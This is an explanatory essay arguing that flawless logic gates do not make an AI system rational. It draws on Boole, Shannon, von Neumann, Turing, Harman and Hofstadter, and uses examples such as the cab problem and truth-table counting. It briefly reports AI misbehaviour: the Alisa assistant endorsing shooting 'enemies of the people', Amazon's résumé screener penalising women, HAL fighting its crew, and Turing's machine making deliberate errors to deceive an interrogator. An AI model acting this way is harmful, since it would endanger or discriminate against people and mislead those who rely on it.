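# Why exact computer hardware does not make an AI system rational

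## The argument, and how a computer is built from logic gates

Digital computers store information as bits, each either 0 or 1. They change these bits with logic gates, circuit elements whose output bit is a fixed function of their input bits. A modern chip contains billions of gates, which almost never make errors in normal operation. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots, run on such chips. Many people infer that an AI system must therefore be logical in the way a clear-headed person is, with sound conclusions and no silly or vicious aims.

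In ordinary words: computers are logical, AI runs on computers, so AI will be logical. Spelled out, the argument needs more than that.

1. Every logic gate in a working computer gives exactly the output that a rule of logic prescribes.
2. A running AI system consists of nothing but such gates at work.
3. Whatever consists entirely of logical steps is itself logical.
4. Whatever is logical reasons soundly and wants sensible things.

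People then conclude that AI will reason soundly, that it will want sensible things, or both. The premises about hardware are roughly true. The doubtful steps are inferring that the whole system is logical because its parts are, and changing what "logical" means along the way.

People also use the same reasoning to belittle machines. They argue that a merely logical machine can never have a hunch or an inspiration, for the same reason that it can never be irrational or confused. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, told an interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence as he understood it included intuition and imagination. He lost a match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and call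 the habit of expecting AI to behave like a stereotypical machine "mechanomorphism".

### Who has made the argument

The argument that exact hardware makes an AI system rational appears mostly in conversation and fiction. Specialists who put it in writing generally do so to reject it, and the people who seem to believe it seldom give all the steps.

Edgar Allan Poe made an early, related argument about the "Turk", a supposed chess-playing automaton exhibited by the showman Johann Maelzel. Poe watched it in 1835, and in April 1836 he argued in the *Southern Literary Messenger* that a person must be hiding inside. One reason he gave was that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a "pure machine" "would always win". He thought that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it would let the machine win a game, extending it further would let the machine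 win every game, and no inventor would stop halfway. Poe was right about the hidden player, but Library of America (2018) finds his essay overconfident about logic-based technologies. Chess programs have since lost many games, at first to people and now to one another.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, added the word "logical" when he retold Poe's story in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He was answering what he called "the old arguments" that machines work by rules and do exactly what people tell them, and so would have to think with perfect logic if they could think at all. He attributed the mistake to designers as much as to the public, because he thought that someone who has built a machine on neat principles easily comes to expect neat behaviour from it.

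A more recent case contains both conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence Robot 'Alisa' Nominated for Russian President*, The Moscow Times (2017) reported that more than 25,000 people had voted within 24 hours to nominate Alisa, the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, for president of Russia. The campaign said that Alisa "depends on logic" and promised a political system of rational decisions and "clear algorithms", which is the conclusion about reasoning. It also said that Alisa "doesn't seek personal advantages", which is the conclusion about aims. It is unclear how many of the voters were serious. The article also reported that a Facebook user had got the assistant to express approval of shooting "enemies of the people".

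Ryan Saavedra, a reporter for the *Daily Wire*, came close to making the argument on 22 January 2019. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had said that facial recognition algorithms carry over racial inequities from the people who make them. Saavedra's post, which Breaker's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Is Absolutely Right About Racist Algorithms* reproduces, summarized this as a claim that "algorithms, which are driven by math, are racist". He did not say that mathematics rules out prejudice, but his mention of math is relevant only if it does.

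The idea appears in a bolder form in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), where the ship's computer, HAL, tells an interviewer that "No 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information" (quoted in Time's *ROBOT: HAL 9000*, 2007). HAL then makes an error, which disproves the boast, and goes on to fight the crew. Isaac Asimov had already distinguished "logical" from "reasonable" in his novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), where a robot is by definition "Logical but not reasonable" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Naked Sun Quotes*). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still thought the expectation that AIs will be logical was common enough to answer as a reader's question, in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*. They reply that AI thinking need not share the qualities of computers, any more than human thinking shares the qualities of neurotransmitters.

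### Bits, gates and the word "logic"

Inside a chip, a bit is usually a voltage. Anything below one threshold counts as 0 and anything above a higher threshold counts as 1, with a gap between them so that small disturbances don't turn one into the other. A gate takes one or more bits as input and outputs one bit, and its truth table lists the output for every possible input. NOT reverses its single input, so 0 gives 1 and 1 gives 0. AND gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. NAND, short for "not and", always gives the opposite of AND.

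| A | B | A AND B | A NAND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND gates are enough to build all the other logic gates. A NAND gate acts as NOT when both of its inputs receive the same bit. Another NAND gate followed by that NOT acts as AND.

The word "logic" in "logic gate" comes from George Boole, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who turned reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" into a kind of algebra. When its letters stand for propositions, each has the value 1 for true or 0 for false. Claude Shannon's *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938) applied the algebra to relays, the electrically operated switches then common in telephone exchanges and motor controls. Shannon gave a closed circuit the value 0 and an open circuit the value 1. He used a plus sign for two circuits in series, which are open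 if either one is open, just as "X or Y" is true if either X or Y is true. Multiplication stood for circuits in parallel, which are open only if both are open, so it corresponded to "and". Because propositions and circuits followed the same basic rules, he could apply any theorem about propositions to relay circuits.

Shannon wanted to use this method to simplify circuits. In one example, he described a network with an expression of thirteen letters, each standing for a relay contact or a switch. By algebra alone, he reduced it to an expression of six letters, which describes a circuit that behaves identically.

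Shannon chose to pair "open" with "true". Engineers today usually do the opposite and write 1 for a closed switch, which lets current flow. The same two switches in series therefore make an OR by Shannon's convention and an AND by the modern one. So the name "logic gate" reflects the algebra that switching circuits and propositions share, and does not mean that the gate infers anything.

Popular histories tend to present the paper as a sudden revolution. *ABC's of Boolean Algebra* (Lytel, 1964) called 1938 the turning point between logic as an abstract system and its use in electronics. *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean* (Bullynck, 2019) is more cautious, noting that others were also working on switching theory and that engineers at first found the algebra usable in only a few situations, alongside other techniques and their own know-how. The algebra's vocabulary nevertheless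 remained in use.

### From gates to programs

In binary notation each column is worth twice the column to its right, so the number two is 10, and adding 1 and 1 means writing 0 and carrying 1. Five NAND gates can add two input bits, A and B, in this way.

- The first gate takes A and B. Both are 1, so it gives 0.
- The second gate takes A and the first gate's output, that is 1 and 0, and gives 1.
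- The third gate takes B and the first gate's output, again 1 and 0, and gives 1.
- The fourth gate takes the outputs of the second and third, 1 and 1, and gives 0. This is the sum digit.
- The fifth gate takes the first gate's output on both of its inputs, 0 and 0, and gives 1. This is the carry.

Reading the carry and then the sum digit gives the answer, 10. The same five gates give the right answer for 0 and 0 (00) and for 1 and 0 (01). Longer numbers need a slightly larger circuit for each column, with a third input for the carry from the column before. Multiplication needs little that is new, because the product of two bits is their AND. A multiplier forms the product of every bit of one number with every bit of the other, shifts the results into their columns and adds them up.

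A computer also needs memory. Two NAND gates can hold a bit for as long as the power is on, if the output of each feeds an input of the other. Other kinds of memory store bits using other devices. Some of the bits in memory are the program's instructions. Part of an instruction specifies an operation, such as "add", and the rest specifies where the numbers are and where the result should go. At each step the processor fetches an instruction and sends the instruction's bits to gates elsewhere on the chip.

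An AND gate can work as a valve. When its control input is 1, it passes on the bit at its other input, and when the control input is 0, it blocks that bit. The bits of an "add" instruction can therefore open the path from the chosen numbers to the adder and close the paths to other circuits. Some instructions change which instruction comes next, depending on an earlier result, such as whether a subtraction came to zero. This lets a program repeat steps or choose between them. The same machine can play chess with one set of instructions in memory and work out a payroll with another, and the truth tables of its gates are the same in both cases.

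### What "exact" means

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann explained exactness by comparing digital machines with analogue ones. An analogue machine represents numbers by physical quantities such as currents or the angles of turning disks. Its parts always add some unknown noise, so it never produces exactly the product of two numbers. A digital machine's parts are imperfect too, but as long as each part stays within its tolerance, the digits are correct, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers gives the exact twenty-digit product.

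Computers need this. Von Neumann estimated that one multiplication to ten decimal places takes about a thousand elementary steps. A million multiplications in sequence, roughly the size of job he thought justified a fast computer, therefore take about a billion steps. One faulty step among so many would hardly matter in a radar set or a microphone, but he estimated that in a computer, a single error in nearly 30 per cent of the steps can ruin the entire result.

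Exact gates do not always produce exact arithmetic. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers can give a twenty-digit product, and a machine with room for only ten digits has to drop the last ten. Similarly, a machine with room for two digits that multiplies 37 by 42 gets 1554, keeps the 15 and loses the 54. The result is the true product plus a small error. Von Neumann pointed out that this round-off error, unlike the noise in an analogue machine, is not random, since the same inputs always give the same error. He dismissed the absolute reliability of digital machines as "practically ineffective" and concluded that their great merit was how easily they reduce such errors, since going from ten digits to eleven makes the machine only about 10 per cent bigger.

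Gate-level exactness means that every gate gives the output its truth table prescribes. It depends on the parts staying within tolerance. It guarantees that the circuit produces the result its design determines for the given inputs, but that result may differ slightly from the number the user wanted.

### Programs whose behaviour comes from training

In a hand-written program, people specify the rules that produce the behaviour. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, wrote its search through possible moves and its scoring of positions, and they could say what each piece of code was for. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, instead turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with billions of stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. A chatbot picks one, appends it to the text and repeats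 the calculation. People write the code for this calculation, but a training program sets the weights. The weights start out more or less random, and the program repeatedly makes small adjustments so that the model's predictions better fit a huge body of text. Further training then favours the kinds of answer the developers want. Both training and use run on the same kinds of logic gates as a payroll program. But the code alone does not explain why the model gave a certain answer, because most of what shapes the answer is in the weights.

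Alisa was also a trained system. Yandex (2017) announced the assistant that October as the product of "deep neural networks trained on massive datasets", so the campaign's "clear algorithms" were largely weights that no programmer had chosen. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin made a similar point in response to the mockery of Ocasio-Cortez. In Columbia Engineering's *Yes, Algorithms Can Be Biased. Here's Why*, he explained that a machine-learning system's outputs reflect the data it learned from. His example was an experimental Amazon system for screening résumés that learned to prefer men, a bias that can arise even when every logic gate gives the correct output. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers edited it to treat those terms neutrally, but they could not be sure that it would not discriminate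 in other ways.

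## What "logical" and "rational" can mean

In the argument that exact hardware makes an AI system rational, "logical" first describes circuits and later describes good judgement. Seven meanings of "logical" and "rational" are relevant to the argument, and a system can fit one without fitting another. Each meaning has a test, though some tests are much easier to run than others.

### Circuits and arguments

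Boolean functions can describe a device if a truth table gives its output for every combination of inputs, including any bits stored in memory. To test a small circuit, an engineer can try every combination and compare the results with the table. A working logic gate passes this test, and so does a staircase light wired to be on when exactly one of its two switches is up, although the light does not think.

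A system is valid in inference if its conclusions follow from its premises. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, a conclusion follows if it is true in every case in which all the premises are true. An argument can therefore be tested by looking for a possible case with true premises and a false conclusion. For arguments built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table checks the cases mechanically, with up to 2^N rows for N basic statements. The check still works when meaningless symbols replace the statements, according to notes on logic from the University of Miami.

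The premises "If it rained, the street is wet" and "It rained" are both true in only one row of the table. "The street is wet" is also true in that row, so it follows from the premises. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens. Someone might instead start from "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet", and conclude that it rained. This argument is invalid because in the row with no rain and a wet street, perhaps because a cleaning lorry went past, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

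The premises of either argument can label the two input switches of a single AND gate, and the conclusion can label its output lamp, which lights when both switches are on. The conclusion follows from the premises in only one of the arguments, but the gate's output matches its truth table for both. Modelling circuits, as Shannon did, is only one use of logic. The logician Graham Priest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes its central use to be working out "what follows from what".

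A valid argument can have a false conclusion. Suppose a paranoid man on a bus believes that everyone who looks at him is a spy. When a woman looks at him, he concludes that she is a spy. His argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. It is not sound, because a sound argument also needs true premises, and his belief about people who look at him is false. We can check the argument's validity by logic alone, but we need evidence about people to find out whether those who glance at strangers on buses are spies.

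### Consistency and evidence

A system is consistent in belief if all of its beliefs could be true together. A truth table can also test this, at least for a few simple beliefs, by showing whether any row makes them all true. Someone can infer validly and still hold inconsistent beliefs. A landlady believes that all her tenants pay on time and that Mr Smith is her tenant, and she validly concludes that Mr Smith pays on time. But she also remembers that he is two months behind. The person who inferred rain from the wet street made an invalid argument but has consistent beliefs, because all three could be true.

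A system is epistemically rational if it forms and revises its beliefs as the evidence warrants. One way to test this is to supply new evidence and see whether the system's confidence moves in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. Another is to keep the evidence fixed and change what the system would like to be true, which should leave its beliefs unchanged. As the philosopher Gilbert Harman explains in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (2011), wanting something to happen can be a reason to make it happen, but not to believe that it has happened.

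Consistency is much easier to achieve than this. Suppose a man believes that a studio crew filmed the moon landings, that the astronauts were actors, and that someone has bribed every engineer who denies it. These beliefs are all false, but they are consistent because they could all be true together. He can keep them consistent indefinitely by assuming another bribe whenever a new witness contradicts him. The problem is that he has so little evidence for the bribes, and comparing his beliefs with one another will not reveal that.

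Evidence can support beliefs that are inconsistent. The standard example is the preface paradox. An author has researched her book carefully and has good grounds for every claim in it. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she says in the preface that at least one of her claims is wrong. If the book makes 300 claims, each independently 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 5 per cent. She seems right to believe each claim and also the preface, but they cannot all be true.

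Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, applies the same thought to people in general. A rational person who knows that she is fallible ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, which makes her beliefs as a whole inconsistent. One objection is that she should only give each claim a high probability instead of flatly believing it, since those probabilities are consistent with one another. Harman replies that finite creatures can reason this way only in very special cases, because the memory and computation needed can grow exponentially.

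### Means, ends and feelings

A system is instrumentally rational if it chooses means that serve its goals, whatever the goals are. Decision theorists make this exact by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, for how much the agent likes it. The agent then chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with a bet that loses €10 or wins €20, with equal chances. Multiplying each result by its probability and adding gives an average gain of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the average gain falls to zero, so someone who simply wants money should prefer the first bet.

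In 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if by this rule. One of the conditions is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A researcher can test this by offering someone a series of choices and looking for preferences that run in a circle. But the conditions apply to preferences held at one time. If the circle appears only over a period of weeks, the person may have changed her mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

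Someone can judge evidence well and still choose badly. A doctor may judge the evidence about smoking correctly, want a long life much more than she wants cigarettes, and smoke anyway. The paranoid man on the bus misjudges the evidence, but given his beliefs and his wish to avoid spies, getting off at the next stop is a sensible choice. Harman also uses an example about routes to show how the standards for belief and choice differ. Mary can rationally pick arbitrarily among several equally good routes, but Bob, who is wondering which way she went, can't rationally pick one arbitrarily and believe that she took it.

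A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. To test whether a system has sensible final goals, one can ask what each of its goals is for until the answers lead to no further goals, then judge the goals that remain. This requires a standard of what is worth wanting, which expected utility theory doesn't contain. Accounts that treat rationality as coherence don't contain one either. For example, *Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2022) requires a person's beliefs, values and intentions to fit together.

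A man might want above all to know how many bricks are in the walls of his town, though he has no use for the number. He divides the town into sections, buys a hand counter, and never counts the same wall twice. His attitudes fit together very well, and he pursues a pointless end efficiently. Philosophers have long disputed whether reason alone could condemn such an end, and David Hume is the best-known sceptic. Another man may want nothing more than the welfare of his family, which is as sensible a final goal as any, and spend their savings on lottery tickets he knows are a bad buy.

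In everyday speech, "logical" often just means unemotional. One could test an AI system for this by keeping the evidence and goals the same, changing only things that would frighten, anger or flatter a person, and seeing whether its answers change. This would detect emotion's influence on the answers, but not whether the system has feelings that don't affect them.

Being free of emotion is different from having sensible goals. A mother terrified for her missing child has a sensible final goal despite her strong emotion, while a murderer who feels nothing and kills for the sake of killing does not. It isn't clear that emotion generally interferes with good reasoning, and Harman thinks it may play a significant role in it.

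### Implication and inference

Harman's 1986 book *Change in View* argues that even a perfect logician might not reason well, because implication is different from inference. Implication is a relation between statements. "P" and "if P then Q" imply "Q" whether or not anybody believes them. Modus ponens is the rule for this implication, and it contains nothing about belief. Inference is how people change their beliefs, which includes dropping old ones as well as adding new ones.

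Suppose a woman believes that the pharmacy is open, and that if it is open, its lights are on. Together these beliefs imply that the lights are on, but she turns the corner and finds the windows dark. Her beliefs and what she sees cannot all be true, and modus ponens does not determine which belief she should give up. The obvious conclusion is that the pharmacy is closed. But if she can see customers moving around inside, she should probably still believe it is open, give up the "if" statement and suspect a power cut. She needs to know something about pharmacies and power cuts to choose well.

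Adding a rule that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to it. The philosopher John Broome observed that every statement implies itself. Under the rule, then, everyone ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they came to believe it. The rule would also require people to hold endless pointless beliefs. For example, someone who believes that she is wearing blue socks would have to believe that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly.

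Harman also finds exceptions to the rule against inconsistency. Someone who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs may see no easy way to remove it, and may have neither the time nor the ability to work out the best repair. She should then sometimes live with the contradiction and try to keep it from affecting the rest of her thinking. Harman thinks most ordinary people should take this attitude towards many paradoxes.

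Harman's critics reasonably reply that logic must matter to reasoning in some way. If a person's beliefs are true, so is everything they imply, and if the beliefs are inconsistent, at least one is false. Anyone who wants true beliefs should care about both facts. Harman does not really deny this. One of the principles in his book is that when a person's beliefs immediately imply something, that "can be a reason" to believe it, and in 1984 he admitted to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, go further and hold that nothing counts as thinking unless people can interpret it as at least minimally sensitive to logic, though a thinker can meet that minimum and still make many mistakes.

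Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic, has proposed a more careful link between logic and belief. Someone who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises without believing its conclusion. This rule fits the pharmacy case because the woman can satisfy it either by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise. But the rule doesn't determine which she should do, so a system could obey it perfectly and still give up the wrong belief every time.

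### Reasoning with limited time and memory

Real reasoners also have too little time and memory to do everything that logic permits. Checking ten independent statements for consistency with a truth table can take 1,024 rows, and checking twenty can take more than a million. *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988) describes an ideal computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had run for 20 billion years, the paper's figure for the time since the Big Bang (the current estimate is about 14 billion), it could not have finished the table for 138 independent statements. That table has more than 3 × 10^41 rows, and any adult has far more than 138 beliefs.

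Truth tables are a crude method, and more sophisticated programs do much better on many practical problems. But consistency checking belongs to a class of problems called NP-complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. No known method solves every problem in this class quickly, and most specialists doubt that one exists. The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that when the logic also includes "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can determine, for every argument, whether the conclusion follows.

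Economists had long described an ideal agent with complete information about its options, perfect foresight and the ability to calculate which option is best. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing this ideal with what he called bounded rationality, which is rational behaviour that suits the information and computing power people and other organisms have.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with an example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit is a matter of mathematics, so a perfectly rational agent in the usual theory would already know it. A human would have to compute it, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. In that case, if every digit looks equally likely, it is rational to guess, even though nine guesses in ten will be wrong.

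Cherniak concluded that a rational agent need make only some of the valid inferences open to it. It may also use rules of thumb that are not valid, provided that they work well enough in its circumstances. For example, inferring rain from a wet street is quick and, in most towns, usually right, but it fails when street cleaners have wet the street. A shortcut is reasonable only if its failures, where the agent actually uses it, do less harm than the extra time and effort of a more careful method would. Even so, an agent that has to reach conclusions in time will make some mistakes. This includes an AI system on faultless hardware, since even Cherniak's ideal computer could not check everything.

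A working logic gate is logical in the sense that a Boolean function can describe it. It is also free of emotion, but only in the sense that any inanimate object is.

| Sense of "logical" or "rational" | Test | Does a working logic gate have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describable by Boolean functions | Does a truth table give the output for every combination of inputs? | Yes |
| Valid in inference | Is there no possible case with true premises and a false conclusion? | No, it draws no conclusions |
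| Consistent in belief | Could all the beliefs be true together? | No, it has no beliefs |
| Epistemically rational | Do the beliefs follow the evidence, whatever the system wants? | No, it has no beliefs |
| Instrumentally rational | Do the choices serve the system's goals? | No, it has no goals |
| Having sensible final goals | Are the things it wants for their own sake worth wanting? | No, it has no goals |
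| Free of emotion | Do the answers stay the same when only the emotional pressure changes? | Only trivially |

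## How a machine that never malfunctions can reach wrong conclusions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine could ever do, including falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. He found the claim that "machines cannot make mistakes" a curious complaint, and was tempted to ask whether this made machines any worse.

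Turing then looked for a form of the complaint that would matter in his "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The interrogator could set some sums and recognize the machine by its perfect accuracy. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. A sample dialogue earlier in his paper may contain one. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and the paper does not comment on the difference.

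Turing thought the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes came from confusing two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that cannot break down, and Turing agreed that these never make mistakes in this sense. An error of conclusion happens when a machine outputs a false statement, and he saw no reason to think that machines could not do that.

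A machine can reach a wrong conclusion only if its outputs mean something, because a voltage is neither true nor false. The eight bits 01000001 stand for the number 65 in one program and for the letter A in another. If they give the age of a woman who is 40, they are false, though the same bits could correctly give the first letter of her name. An engineer can confirm that every gate on the chip followed its truth table, but finding the error requires knowing what the bits stand for and how old the woman is.

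Turing gave two examples. One was a machine that only types "0 = 1" repeatedly, which he admitted was perverse. The other was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, which means generalizing from observed cases. Any such method will sometimes give a false result. Suppose a program has to predict how many regions a circle contains when straight lines join every pair of points on its edge, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside. For one to five points, the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The program finds that doubling fits every case so far, correctly multiplies 16 by 2, and predicts 32 regions for six points, but the actual number is 31.

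Most people make the same guess, so it would be harsh to call this bad reasoning. A conclusion can be the best one on the evidence and still be false. No improvement to the hardware would have helped, because the program needed either a sixth case or some geometry.

Turing suspected that popular beliefs about the limits of machines came from induction too. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Induction could also explain the belief that computers are always right, because most people's early experience of computers includes a pocket calculator that never gets a sum wrong.

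### One gate and two arguments

Even a single AND gate can reason badly without malfunctioning. Let P be "the patient has measles" and Q be "the patient has a fever". A bit of 1 means that the machine accepts a statement, and 0 means that it does not.

| | First input | Second input | Output | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of labels | It accepts "if P then Q" | It accepts P | Accept Q | Modus ponens |
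| Second set of labels | It accepts "if P then Q" | It accepts Q | Accept P | Affirming the consequent |

With the first set of labels, the gate's output represents the conclusion that a patient with measles has a fever. The gate itself is unchanged with the second set, but its output now represents the conclusion that a patient with a fever has measles. This is the same mistake as inferring rain from a wet street.

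A fallacy doesn't always lead to a false conclusion. If the patient does have measles, the badly labelled gate gives the right diagnosis for a bad reason. If she has flu, the diagnosis is false even though both premises are true.

Calling a gate an "AND gate" does not guarantee valid reasoning either. Suppose a designer keeps the first set of labels but lets a low voltage mean "accepts" and a high voltage mean "does not accept". This choice is as legitimate as Shannon's pairing of "open" with "true". An AND gate's output is low whenever either input is low, so the machine accepts that the patient has a fever as soon as it accepts the general rule about measles, even if nobody has examined her.

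Relabeling the bits can correct the error when a gate is lying on a workbench, but in a working system the rest of the wiring limits what the bits can mean. If the second input comes from a thermometer and the output prints a notice saying that the patient has measles, renaming the wire will not make the notice true.

A malfunction can even prevent wrong conclusions. If the badly labelled gate breaks and its output sticks at 0, the machine will stop diagnosing measles in patients who have flu. Repairing the gate would bring back the false diagnoses.

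### Right arithmetic and the wrong probability

Many conclusions are judgments of how likely something is, and a machine can get these wrong too, even when it calculates perfectly. A standard example is the cab problem, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are blue and 15 per cent are green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says that the cab was green. A court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was green?

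Suppose there were 1,000 such accidents, with the cabs in the same proportions as in the city and the same witness at each.

| | Witness says green | Witness says blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab was green | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Cab was blue | 170 | 680 | 850 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The witness says "green" 290 times and is right in 120 of them, or about 41 per cent. He mistakes only a fifth of the blue cabs for green ones, but there are so many blue cabs that these mistakes outnumber his correct reports of green. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result directly:

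P(green, given that he says green) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

Most people give a much higher figure. In three studies with a total of 147 participants, both the median answer and the most common one were 80 per cent. Bar-Hillel found the same pattern in a further group, where only about a tenth gave answers close to 41 per cent. She called the misleading argument "very seductive": the witness is right 80 per cent of the time and said the cab was green, so the chance that it was green is 80 per cent. Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main cause, since half the people whom other researchers offered a choice of reasoned statements about which information was relevant chose the one saying that only the witness's accuracy mattered.

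A program can make the same mistake. The simplest version looks up the witness's accuracy and prints it. A more elaborate version uses Bayes' rule, but its programmer assumed that the cab was equally likely to be blue or green before the witness testified. It calculates 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, adds them to get 0.50, divides 0.40 by 0.50 and reports 0.80. Every step of the arithmetic is correct, and the answer would be correct too if the city had equal numbers of blue and green cabs.

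An output of 80 per cent is right if it means how often the witness identifies colours correctly, but wrong if it means the probability that this cab was green. The logic gates do the same thing in either case. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, also give 41 per cent as the correct probability and point out that reaching it requires both the witness's reliability and the base rate of cab colours.

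The 41 per cent figure also depends on assuming that green cabs have hit-and-run accidents in proportion to their numbers. If the green company's drivers were reckless enough to cause half of all such accidents, 80 per cent would be the better estimate. To choose between the two figures, the programmer needs information about cab drivers that the circuit diagram does not contain.

### Counting the circuits

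We can check whether these examples are unusual by counting the possible circuits built from exact gates and seeing whether most of them give sensible answers.

NAND gates can be combined to form a circuit for any truth table. Besides NOT and AND, they can form OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. This is done by inverting both inputs and feeding the results to another NAND gate. Building the circuit for a given table then takes three steps.

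1. Find the rows of the table in which the output should be 1.
2. For each of these rows, combine all the inputs with AND, after reversing those that are 0 in that row. The result is 1 for that row and for no other.
3. Join the results with OR, so that the final output is 1 in exactly the chosen rows.

If the output should always be 0, there are no such rows, so the circuit instead combines any input with its own reverse by AND, which always gives 0. The recipe often uses more gates than necessary, but it works for any table, whether the answers in it are correct or nonsense.

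The number of possible tables grows very quickly with the number of input bits. A table with n input bits has 2^n rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) different tables with one output. Two bits give four rows and 16 tables, including those for AND and NAND. Four bits give 16 rows and 65,536 tables, and six bits give 64 rows and more than 18 billion billion tables.

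A circuit with four input bits can compare two numbers from 0 to 3. The first two bits are one number, the last two are the other, and the circuit should output 1 if the first number is larger. Each of the 16 cases has one right answer, so exactly one of the 65,536 possible truth tables is right in every case. Another 16 are wrong in one case, and 120 are wrong in two. One of these 120 results from a shortcut, comparing only the left-hand bit of each number. The shortcut correctly outputs 1 when the numbers are 3 and 1, but wrongly outputs 0 when they are 1 and 0 or 3 and 2. Most tables are right in about half the cases, and 12,870 are right in exactly eight. One table is wrong in every case, and an engineer can build it just by adding a NOT gate to the output of the correct circuit.

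Exact gates can produce any of the 65,536 tables, including all the wrong ones. Their exactness only ensures that a circuit built for a particular table will keep giving that table's answers.

Engineers look for the right circuit rather than choosing one at random, and training pushes an AI system towards outputs that fit its examples, so the count does not show that wrong answers are likely. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI systems give them. But the count does show that if a circuit is right, it is because of how its table was selected. Testing is one way to select a table, and it can leave gaps. If a circuit for the comparison task passes tests on 12 of the 16 cases, 16 tables still fit all the results, and only one of them is right in the other four cases. An engineer could test those four as well, but a system that accepts whole pages of text has far too many possible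 inputs to test them all.

The tables above describe circuits without memory, but a result of Turing's covers whole computers. He considered "discrete state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A table can list the next state for each current state and input. A digital computer can follow such a table, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it can mimic any discrete state machine.

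A computer can work perfectly and still make bad predictions if it is programmed to copy a machine that makes them. Suppose a fairground fortune-telling machine picks one of 20 printed cards according to which coin a customer inserts. A computer can be programmed to give the same predictions. A more reliable computer will reproduce them more faithfully, but they will be no more likely to come true.

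### Hofstadter on levels

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a system can be rational on one level and irrational on another (chapter XVII, "Irrational and Rational Can Coexist on Different Levels"). He was answering people who thought that a computer must be logical on every level because its parts work faultlessly.

Hofstadter called this a confusion of levels, which means assuming that a property shown at one level of description also holds at another, without an argument that links them. We can describe a computer at the level of gates, by the bits entering and leaving each gate, or at the level of behaviour, by what it concludes, does and aims at. Hofstadter's example resembles the machine that types "0 = 1". A programmer can instruct a computer to print a series of illogical statements, and the computer makes no mistake when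 it prints them. It would make a mistake only if it printed something else, such as a sensible remark.

Hofstadter then compared computers with brains. A neuron, or nerve cell, fires when the total of its incoming signals passes a threshold, and it adds those signals correctly. Yet a person whose neurons all work properly can still believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Similarly, when a customer cannot decide between two kinds of hamburger, her indecision depends on a great many neurons firing in an orderly way.

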